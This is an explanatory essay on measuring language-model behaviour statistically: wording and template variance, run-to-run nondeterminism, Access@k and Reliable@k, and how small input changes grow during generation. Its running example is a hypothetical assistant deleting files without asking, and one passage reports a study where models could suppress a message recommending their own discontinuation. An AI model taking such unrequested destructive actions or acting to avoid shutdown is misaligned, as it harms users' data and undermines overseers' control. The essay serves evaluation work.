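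With these values in the formula, wording accounts for 55% of the uncertainty in the overall rate, the choice of requests for 41% and repeats for 4%. If the eight deletions had been spread randomly across the ten formulations, the rate and the interval would be the same, but the wording variance would be near zero. The company would want to distinguish these cases, because in the first the assistant misreads particular phrasings, while in the second it is slightly unreliable on those requests however people phrase them.

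### When every request shares a template

Many tests put every question into the same template, such as a fixed opening instruction. Whatever effect the template has, it has on the whole test, so it doesn't average out over requests. With $T$ templates, the variance gains a term

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T}$$

that contains no $R$. Suppose the deletion rate varies between equally sensible system prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who tests one of them has an error of up to about 4 points either way from this source alone, and would still have it with 200,000 requests. Testing ten system prompts would reduce it to 1.2 points.

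Template error depends on what the forecast covers. The company will use one particular system prompt, so a test of that prompt has no template error, but applying the result to a different system prompt introduces it. The rewordings can also introduce it. If a language model writes them all from the same few instructions, such as "make it formal", the 200 formal versions may share a quirk that clustering by request won't account for.

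The opposite mistake is to read too much into differences between templates. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random subsets of each of two tests. Even with 200 questions per subset, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only 20 to 60% of the subsets. For one model on one test, a different prompt ranked first on each of the five subsets. Clearly bad prompts did badly every time, but the order of the good ones depended heavily on which questions were in the subset.

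### When nothing changes between runs

Repeated runs on identical input show how much a model varies by itself, and agents can vary a lot. The largest study of this is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They tested three open models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for agents to fix, with automated tests to check the fixes. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work on a task.

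The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one run each, so some of those improvements are probably luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference between two agents requires about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and that a 1-point difference requires 36.

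Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation between runs in any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. Qwen3-32B, for example, still scored anywhere from 19.8 to 25.2% in one scaffold. The change also lowered the share of tasks solved by DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in coding, from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to reduce variation may therefore forecast the behavior of a worse or better assistant than the one people will use.

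The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

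An average over runs hides how repeatable the successes are. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore report two further numbers. The first, $\text{pass@}k$, estimates the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and the second, $\text{pass\^{}}k$, the share that it solves every time. If the agent solved a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $m$ were all successes is

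$$\frac{c\,(c-1)\cdots(c-k+1)}{m\,(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}$$

Averaging this over all tasks gives $\text{pass\^{}}k$. Replacing $c$ with the number of failures, $m-c$, gives the chance that all $k$ runs failed. Subtracting that chance from 1 and then averaging over tasks gives $\text{pass@}k$. DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

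These numbers also show how much the tasks differ. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and under 1% all five times. The real figures are much closer together, so there must be many tasks that the agent solves nearly every time or almost never. For a harmful behaviour, the chance that it happens at least once often matters more than the chance that it happens every time. If an assistant deletes files in 4% of runs on a risky request, a user who repeats that request every week will probably have files deleted within a year.

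Ten runs on the same 500 tasks do not measure how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen. The standard deviation between this agent's runs was 1.5 points. If each run used a new random set of 500 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points, because the tasks would vary too. Repeating the benchmark on the same tasks, even a hundred times, would not reduce this added variation.

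### Why temperature 0 does not give identical runs

Even at temperature 0, where there is no deliberate randomness, identical input often produces different outputs because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

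Language models compute very long sums, often in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change a result in BF16 even when the more precise FP32 gives the same answer in either order. The changes are tiny, but they can determine which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied.

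The order can also change between two runs on the same machine. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) argued, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that the main cause is variation in the number of other people using the service. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Horace He and the lab disagreed with a common explanation, which was that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order.

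The effects can be large on long answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises tests in which Yuan and colleagues varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size across 12 set-ups. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, accuracy under greedy decoding differed by up to 9%, or about three of the 30 problems, and the length of answers differed by up to 9,000 tokens. Models that reason at length diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem, so that finding doesn't depend on a few answers.

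The method from He and Thinking Machines Lab removes this variation by keeping the order of addition the same whatever the batch size, but it makes the main calculations about 20% slower and works only within one type of chip. Most evaluators use a company's servers and can't apply it. They also don't need to, since users will encounter the same variation. At ordinary temperatures, repeats capture the rounding effects along with the deliberate randomness. The repeats should be hours or days apart, though, because five requests sent together on a quiet night might all get the same batch size and produce less varied answers than requests spread over a week of real use.

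### How much of the variation comes from wording

Published estimates of the share of variation due to wording range from almost none to about half, largely because researchers divide by different totals. *EconEvals* (2025) reports one of the lowest estimates.

Six models answered questions about choosing between money now and money later, under 36 prompts that differed in the human names they contained. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variance in measured patience, and differences between prompts explained 0.31%, which could be due to chance. But swapping names is a mild change, and the six models differed so much in patience that any other source of variation would explain only a small share.

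Romanou and colleagues analyzed each model separately, so differences between models couldn't inflate the total variance. They split the variance in correctness into one part from differences in difficulty between questions and another from differences in results across altered versions of the same question. The second part was roughly half the total for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each altered question only once, so this part also includes any variation between identical runs, and they describe it as an upper limit. Even two repeats per version would have let them separate the effect of the alterations from that variation.

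Unlike the previous two studies, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) separates a prompt's main effect from its interactions. A main effect shifts results in the same direction everywhere, while interactions raise some results and lower others. Hardy and Kim used several kinds of prompt to have 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and broke down the variance of the squared error.

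| Source | Share of variance (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.02 |
| Model alone | 0.07 |
| Prompt and model together | 0.02 |
| Prompt, model and transcript together | 0.14 |
| Model, aspect of teaching and transcript together | 0.19 |
| All four together, plus unexplained noise | 0.24 |

No prompt was reliably better or worse overall, but the prompt did make a difference for a given model and lesson. The 0.02 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58, because a handful of prompts is too few to estimate how much prompts in general vary. The interval for the 0.14 is much narrower, from 0.04 to 0.17. These are shares of error in a rating task, so there's no reason to expect the same numbers for file deletion.

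The pattern fits the earlier result from Faghih and colleagues, in which a model's score stayed the same under rewording while many individual verdicts changed. Interactions cancel out in an average over many requests, but they still affect an employee who has one request and words it one way, so an evaluator should keep the results for each request as well as the overall rate.

### How many formulations and repeats to use

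In the file-deletion example, the overall rate has a margin of error of 0.96 points. An evaluator who could afford another 10,000 runs would reduce it to 0.95 by doubling the repeats, 0.81 by doubling the formulations, or 0.68 by doubling the requests. To estimate only the overall rate, it is best to use as many requests as possible and run each one once.

Requests from real staff cost more than runs do, however, and so do rewordings that someone has checked by hand. If a new request costs $c_{\text{request}}$, a new formulation $c_{\text{wording}}$ and a run $c_{\text{run}}$, the most efficient numbers are

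$$F = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{request}}}{c_{\text{wording}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}} \qquad K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{wording}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}}$$

Suppose adding a request takes as many resources as adding ten formulations, and adding a formulation takes as many as ten runs. With the variances from the example, the evaluator should use about 12 formulations per request and 2 repeats of each. The five repeats in the original plan are more than necessary for estimating the overall rate, though they give a more precise estimate for each formulation. A pilot on about 20 requests can provide rough estimates of the variances.

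In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) describe how to choose the number of versions to run for tests that share a template. The evaluator first sets an acceptable error, which they suggest should be at most 1 percentage point with 90% confidence. A reference model then takes the whole test 100 times, each time with a new random combination of instructions, option order and formatting. The evaluator draws many subsets of $n$ results from the 100 and checks how far each subset's average and variance fall from those of the full set. Every other model is then tested on $n$ versions, using the smallest $n$ for which the deviations are nearly always acceptable.

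The number of templates needed varied with the test and the model. As a rough guide, if scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across templates, four templates keep their average within a point of the true value about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it takes about 35. The recipe will give somewhat lower numbers when $n$ is large, because a subset of 50 out of 100 already contains half of the results it is compared with. Lior and colleagues spent $420 running their reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, and found that they could have used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to choose a safe number instead.

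An earlier method saves runs by filling in the gaps with a statistical model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), borrowed an idea from school examinations, where students who sit different questions can still get comparable marks. They give each template $i$ a score $\theta_i$ for how much it helps, and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, and assume that

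$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Their method, PromptEval, runs a small, balanced selection of the possible pairs, estimates the $\theta$s and $\beta$s from the results, and predicts the rest. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. An evaluator can use this distribution to find the median score or the score of the worst 5% of templates. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the latter as a guide to what inexperienced users will get.

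The equation has no interaction term between template and question, so it assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. Hardy and Kim's results suggest that this is often untrue. PromptEval can therefore estimate with little compute how much the average score depends on the template, but it is poor at identifying which requests go wrong under which wording. For the file assistant, identifying those requests matters more than estimating the average effect.

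### Whether the scorer creates the sensitivity

Hua and colleagues suggest that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of scoring than a flaw in the models. This is a serious objection, because nearly all of Gemma-2's variation across templates disappeared when they changed the scoring method. If a scorer marks correct answers wrong because their format is unusual, those errors add to the wording variance, and the nested design cannot remove them.

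However, that result concerns average scores, which can hold steady while individual answers change. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* reports stable accuracy on tests where changing the prompt switched a large share of answers between correct and incorrect, including over 50% on some tests, such as the medical test Med-HALT. This evidence isn't conclusive alone, because a bad scorer can also change individual verdicts. Hua and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they had people mark the answers, and the verdict on about a quarter of the questions still depended on the template.

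Comparing rewordings with identical reruns also helps distinguish real variation from judging errors. When Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 8B, answers differed in correctness far more often between wordings than between reruns of one wording. Random mistakes by the judge would raise both rates. Judging errors could explain the gap only if the judge made different kinds of mistakes on answers to different wordings, which is possible but much less likely.

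Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Lior and colleagues found that scores still varied on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when a judge model compared the answers with the correct ones. But for each version, they also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. For a model that gets 40% right, this sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues used automated tests, which rule out variation from a judge model, and showed that identical runs differ, but they didn't vary the wording.

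An evaluator can measure how much variation comes from the scorer by saving every run and scoring it again, because any change in the score must then come from the scorer. For *OpenVAM* (2026), a judge model scored the same outputs three times, and the rank correlations between rounds were 0.93 to 0.95. A judge can be consistent and still wrong, so a second judge with different instructions is a harder test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes rescoring all 30,000 responses with a new rubric that used a 0 to 100 scale instead of 0 to 3. One of the main findings, that a measurement of the model's internal state didn't predict the judge's score, held under both rubrics.

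Consistent mistakes matter most for uncommon behaviours. If a judge wrongly reports a deletion in 2% of the runs where none happened, a true rate of 4% becomes 5.9%, and extra runs won't correct the error. The file-deletion test mostly avoids this problem because the evaluator can check the computer's log. Where there is no log, the evaluator should read a random sample of the cases in which a rewording changed the verdict. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns how often chatbots recommend particular brands, gives examples of errors to look for, such as a program counting a common word as a brand name or a negative mention as a recommendation. If 10 of 50 such changes turn out to be scoring errors, roughly a fifth of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring.

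## Turning the runs into a forecast of behaviour

The file-deletion test gives the evaluator a table with one row for each of the 200 requests and 50 outcomes per row. The share of 1s in each row estimates the probability that the assistant will delete a file without asking when an employee makes that request in some ordinary wording. In the example, the estimate is 0 for 150 requests and 16% for the other 50.

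A single run per request can't provide such a probability, because it gives only 0 or 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once would give 7.6% of prompts the wrong safety label, and recommends at least three samples of each. Three is still too few to measure a rate, because a request with a 16% deletion rate would show no deletions in three runs 59% of the time.

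Each row also shows how much the formulations differ. For the 50 troublesome requests, the assistant deletes files in 80% of runs under two formulations and never under the other eight, so the ten rates have a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. As in the earlier variance calculation, part of this spread is due to chance. With only one run per formulation, the spread adds no information, because the standard deviation of 0s and 1s is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which depends only on the rate $p$.

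### What an average hides

The 200 probabilities average 4%, but no request in the test has a deletion rate of 4%. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* describes the same problem in weather forecasting, where every member of an ensemble may contain a severe storm, each in a different place, while the average shows only a weak one. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* therefore recommends that forecasters present the average together with the spread or the probabilities of particular events.

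The 4% is still the right number for predicting total deletions. If the staff make 1,000 such requests a day, the company should expect about 40 deletions a day, however the risk is distributed. But suppose an employee makes the same request five times, worded differently each time. If every request had a 4% deletion rate, the chance of at least one deletion would be $1 - 0.96^5$, or 18.5%. In the example, three quarters of requests carry no risk and the other quarter carry a risk of $1 - 0.84^5$, or 58%, so the average across all requests is 14.5%.

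An overall refusal rate can be just as uninformative. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) gave several models roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, many of them paraphrases of each other. Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5%. The researchers then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed them. The score exceeded their threshold for "confusion" in 41% of refusals for Mistral 7B, 21% for Mistral Nemo and 0.4% for Qwen. Because the score combines signals such as token probabilities, these figures don't show how often a model accepted one paraphrase and refused another. A refusal rate for each request would be easier to interpret.

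Averages also depend on which situations the evaluator tests. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models opportunities to act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Their first tests typically produced no such behaviour, so they changed the tests until some appeared. An average rate from these tests would be a poor guide to ordinary use, and the researchers concentrate instead on how much particular changes raise or lower the rate.

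### Accessibility and the reliability curve

Faghih and colleagues have worked out a set of summaries that keep the differences between requests. They start from $A_q$, the success probability across formulations defined earlier, and call it the request's accessibility. Their reliability curve gives the share of requests whose accessibility is at least $\tau$, for every $\tau$ from 0 to 1:

$$R(\tau) = \Pr_q\left[A_q \ge \tau\right]$$

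In the file-deletion example, a quarter of the requests have a deletion rate of 16%, so the curve is at 25% for $0 < \tau \le 0.16$ and at 0 for larger $\tau$. The area under the curve always equals the mean, which here is 0.25 × 0.16, or 4%.

Two further measures describe what happens over $k$ independently chosen formulations of the same request. Access@$k$ is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once, and Reliable@$k$ is the chance that it occurs every time, both averaged over requests:

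$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1-(1-A_q)^k\right] \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^k\right]$$

These measures resemble pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ for agents, except that the wording changes between attempts. When $k$ is 1, both equal the mean. Their names suit a desirable behaviour, such as a correct answer. For file deletion, Access@5 is the 14.5% chance of at least one deletion, which the company wants to be low.

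Two models can have the same mean success rate but behave differently on individual requests. For example, one model could always succeed on 60% of requests and always fail on the rest, while another could succeed 60% of the time on every request.

| | Mean | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

B is the better choice for someone who can try again until an answer works, and A is better for someone who needs the right answer every time. The rankings reverse because the two models spread their successes differently across requests. For example, suppose B answers each of two requests correctly 60% of the time. Changing these probabilities to 100% and 20% keeps the mean the same. The average chance of five successes in five attempts rises from 8% to 50%, because one request now always succeeds, while the average chance of at least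 one success falls from 99% to 84%. Making the probabilities more unequal without changing their mean always has these two effects. Faghih and colleagues prove that if two models have equal means and their reliability curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher to the right of the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@$k$ and no better on Access@$k$, for every $k$.

Real models usually fall between A and B. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the success rates of individual questions roughly follow a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution, where $p$ is the model's mean. This is a U-shaped curve with most questions near 0 or 1. For a mean of 60%, it implies an 83% chance of at least one success in five and a 34% chance of five out of five. The distribution comes from pooled answers to individual questions and doesn't isolate the effect of wording, so it is only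 a rough guide to accessibility.

### How much real models differ

Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. On each benchmark, every model answered the same questions in the same wordings, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. The figures below are medians across models.

| Benchmark | Correct on original wording | Correct on every wording | Correct on at least one | Depends on wording |
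|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

SimpleQA looks stable only because most models get nearly all of its questions wrong, however they are worded. On the other benchmarks, whether a model answers correctly depends on the wording for between a fifth and just over half of the questions. Testing more wordings would probably raise these shares, because a model that answers a question correctly under 90% of wordings still has a 48% chance of answering correctly under all seven wordings chosen at random.

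Among 118 pairs of models whose means differed by at most 2 points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 favoured different models in 62 pairs (53%). This is less surprising given that, for $k = 2$, the two measures always add up to twice the mean. If two models have equal means, the one ahead on Access@2 must be behind on Reliable@2 by the same amount. The size of the reversals is more informative. Most were small, with both gaps exceeding 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's Llama on MMLU, whose means were within 0.1 points of each other. Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

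Random sampling alone might produce the same patterns. To check, Faghih and colleagues ran four models on three of the benchmarks, with seven wordings per question and five samples of each, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right. Using five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five correct answers by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

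The same choice matters a lot for the file assistant. An employee who picks one of the ten wordings at random and uses it five times has a 5% chance of losing a file, while an employee who changes the wording each time has a 14.5% chance. An evaluator who measured risk only by repeating identical prompts would report 5%.

The study is a limited guide to deployed assistants because a language model wrote the formulations, most of the models were small (the largest open one had 32 billion weights), and the main results use greedy decoding. The benchmarks also test capability, which may not depend on wording in the same way as misbehaviour does.

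*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on larger models. The study tested 46 models on instructions such as word limits, and counted a success only if the model satisfied all ten related prompts in a set. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but completed only about 78% of the sets. If each prompt had independently had the same 4.1% chance of failure, it would have completed 66%, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain sets. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rose from 17th place on the original prompts to 7th on complete sets. Changes in wording are only part of the reason models scored lower on complete sets, because some prompts in each set also changed the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

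### Estimating these measures from limited runs

Raising each request's measured rate to the fifth power overestimates Reliable@5 on average. Suppose a request's true accessibility is 50% and the evaluator tries one formulation. The measured rate is either 0 or 1, so its fifth power averages 50%, but the true chance of five successes is about 3%. For similar reasons, calculating Access@5 directly from the measured rates gives an estimate that is too low on average.

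Faghih and colleagues avoid the bias by using the counting method for pass^$k$ and pass@$k$, but they pick $k$ of the tested formulations at random instead of $k$ repeated runs. If nine of ten formulations succeed, for example, the estimate of Reliable@5 is 50%, while $0.9^5$ is 59%. The equivalent calculation for file deletion, with five runs per formulation, gives a 16.4% chance of at least one deletion. The earlier figure of 14.5% came from treating the measured 16% rates as exact.

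This method needs at least $k$ formulations per request. When $k$ exceeds the number of formulations, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a Beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to the results of all requests together and calculate the measures from the fitted curve. They tested this on data with 80 attempts per question, using five of the attempts to predict results over 60. On a science benchmark with 3,600 questions, the average error was 13.7 points when they plugged in the measured rates and 1.4 points with the fitted curve. On mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points. They recommend the counting method when there are enough attempts to use it. Their main tests repeated identical questions, so it is less certain how well the fitted curve works across rewordings.

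Fitting all requests together also helps with the 150 requests that showed no deletions, since their true rates may not be exactly 0. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate, which combines the results for each question with a prior assumption about which rates are plausible. The prior needs care when the behaviour is uncommon. If the evaluator assumes that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, a request with no deletions in 50 runs gets an estimated rate of 1.9%, and the overall estimate rises from 4% to 5.8%. A curve fitted to all 200 requests would reflect that most of them showed no deletions.

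### Which summary to report

The mean is the best single number when many people each make a request once and the harms add up, as with the 40 deletions a day. Access@$k$ suits tasks where mistakes are easy to catch and the user can try again, such as writing code that must pass automated tests. Retries can change how models compare. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the gap between a small and a large model shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0 when each had 32 attempts. Reliable@$k$ is better when nobody checks the output or another program acts on it immediately.

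Some deployments call for a forecast of the worst case. A hospital, for example, might care more about a model's worst answer than its average one. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports the expected worst score among $k$ answers to the same clinical case. For Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B, that score fell by two thirds as $k$ rose to 10. Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2-70B-chat's worst performance across equivalent wordings was 9.4%, 45.5 points below its best, and the researchers found no easy way to identify the worst wording in advance.

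The worst case found also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. An evaluator who tried only five of the ten wordings would miss both risky ones in 22% of the troublesome requests. Luck can also exaggerate the worst case. If all ten wordings had the same 16% deletion rate and each were run five times, the worst of them would still show a rate of about 43% on average. The evaluator should therefore state how many wordings they tried and run the worst one again before reporting its rate.

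A company that writes its own prompt template can choose the best one. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) recommend that such companies compare models by their scores with their best templates, checked on new examples, and that developers of general-purpose models report the average over templates. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first place with a best score of 0.74 but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by 1 minus the gap between best and average. The model that averaged 0.17 gets a combined score of 0.32, the same as a model that scored 0.32 with every template would get, so readers would need the separate scores to tell them apart.

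The whole reliability curve is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know how readers will use the model or is comparing two versions of it. Faghih and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in six Qwen3 models and found that accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3.0 points, while the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. Accessibility rose for 25% of questions and fell for 32%. Some of these changes may not be real, because rerunning a model changed the measured accessibility of 5.5 to 11.6% of questions on GSM8K.

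The extra information doesn't have to take more runs. Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings of half the questions, which takes as many runs as testing every question once. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this nearly always estimated the mean, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points. That is precise enough to compare models on a benchmark, but not to estimate a deletion rate of 4%, because the error could be larger than the rate.

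## How a small input change grows while the model generates text

The measures described so far reduce each run to one result, such as whether the assistant deleted a file. But a run may involve thousands of tokens, and at every token a small difference in the request can change what the model does. Spread therefore depends on the length of the output as well as on the request.

### From a different word to a different action

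A language model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers that repeatedly adjust it. Researchers call the list at any later stage a hidden state. The hidden state that comes out of the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Under greedy decoding, a small change to the request spreads as follows:

1. The change slightly alters the hidden states of the request.
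2. Attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, carries the difference forward into the hidden states of later tokens.
3. The difference nudges the scores for each new token. Usually the same token still has the highest score, so the text stays the same.
4. At some point the top two tokens may have almost equal scores. The nudge reverses their order, and the model writes a different token.
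5. That token joins the context and influences everything after it.

Step 4 depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up:

$$m = z_1 - z_2$$

Suppose the file assistant has listed a folder and written "These drafts are". The two highest-scoring candidates for the next word are "outdated" at 8.00 and "unfinished" at 7.98. If a small input change raises the score of "unfinished" by 0.03, it becomes the top candidate. The assistant is probably more likely to delete the drafts if it has just called them outdated. If the scores were 8 and 3, the same change would leave "outdated" as the top candidate.

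At a temperature $T$ above 0, a runner-up that trails by a margin $m$ is $e^{-m/T}$ times as likely as the top token, so even runs with identical inputs tend to diverge where margins are small. A small input change then shifts the token probabilities instead of reversing the choice. If only two tokens are plausible and the margin goes from 0.1 to −0.1, greedy decoding switches from one to the other, but at temperature 1 the first token's probability falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. Two individual runs may still end up very different, but the behaviour rate over many runs could change very little.

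A longer output gives a small input change more chances to flip a token. If every token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip would be 1% after 10 tokens and 63% after 1,000. Real margins vary too much for the rate to be constant, and sometimes they grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured the margins of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when it got stuck repeating a passage. The smallest margin in each repetition had a median of 0.36 in the second repetition and 3.63 by the twentieth, so this kind of text becomes harder to disturb as it gets longer.

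### Measuring the rate of growth

For systems such as the weather, the standard measure of how fast a small difference grows is the Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{d_0\to 0}\ \frac{\ln d_t - \ln d_0}{t}$$

Here $d_0$ is the initial size of the difference between two states, and $d_t$ is its size after $t$ steps. The inner limit takes the initial difference to zero, and the outer limit averages its growth over infinitely many steps. Nearby states converge if $\lambda$ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive, with $d_t \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$ until the difference is as large as the system allows.

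With an exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of one millionth takes about 138 steps to grow to size 1. Making the starting difference a thousand times smaller adds only 69 steps. This is why better measurements of the atmosphere extend weather forecasts by so little. With a reliable exponent for language models, an evaluator could do the same calculation for prompts.

The formula doesn't fit generated text well, because two texts can't differ by a vanishingly small amount. If the starting change is small enough, greedy decoding writes the same tokens. If it is slightly larger, a token changes and the difference jumps from zero. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, proposed a version of the exponent for generated text, but acknowledged that choosing discrete tokens makes infinitesimal changes hard to analyse. Farid adds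 that the state of the system is the whole context, which gets longer with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. Much of the classical theory assumes a state of fixed size.

Hidden states look more promising because they consist of ordinary numbers, but computers round those numbers. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed embeddings in tiny steps and measured the effect on the final hidden state of two open models. Most steps had no effect, but a few made the hidden state jump. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA questions, the median sensitivity was 0 and the mean was nearly 9 million. The mean was so high because the calculation divides a small jump by a far smaller step. For larger changes, the sensitivity roughly matched the prediction from the network's derivatives. The result therefore depends on the size of the change, but an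 exponent is supposed to be independent of it.

Islam and colleagues also adjusted one prompt until its top two next tokens were nearly tied, then tested a fine grid of tiny changes around that point. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, so near a tie, even the direction of a small change may not predict which token ranks first.

### Identical at first, then suddenly different

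In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed pairs of runs token by token. They used greedy decoding with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. To make each pair, they added random noise to the prompt's embeddings. The noise had a total size of 0.00025 to 0.0005, about the size of the rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic.

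In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. While the tokens matched, the distance between the runs' hidden states sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Once a token differed, the distance rose sharply and then levelled off. An exponential curve fits such a jump poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before the two outputs first differ. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran at temperature 0 also produced the same opening words before their outputs diverged.

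A negative exponent early in a run therefore does not guarantee stability. An evaluator who compared only the first few dozen tokens might conclude that the change had no effect, even though the hidden states still differed.

The experiment is less informative about ordinary rewordings. A paraphrase replaces whole tokens, a far larger change than rounding-sized noise, so the quiet phase may be much shorter. Jaca and colleagues studied how the text separates but did not measure how often the model's final answer changed.

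They tested the role of attention by limiting how many recent tokens the model could draw on. The effect of this window wasn't a simple increase or decrease:

| Attention window | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The runs never diverged | Nothing could pass from the prompt to later tokens |
| Very small | They diverged almost at once | The altered tokens made up most of what the model could use |
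| Medium | They never diverged | Shared context weakened the change until the prompt dropped out of the window |
| Large | They diverged, but later | The altered prompt stayed within reach |

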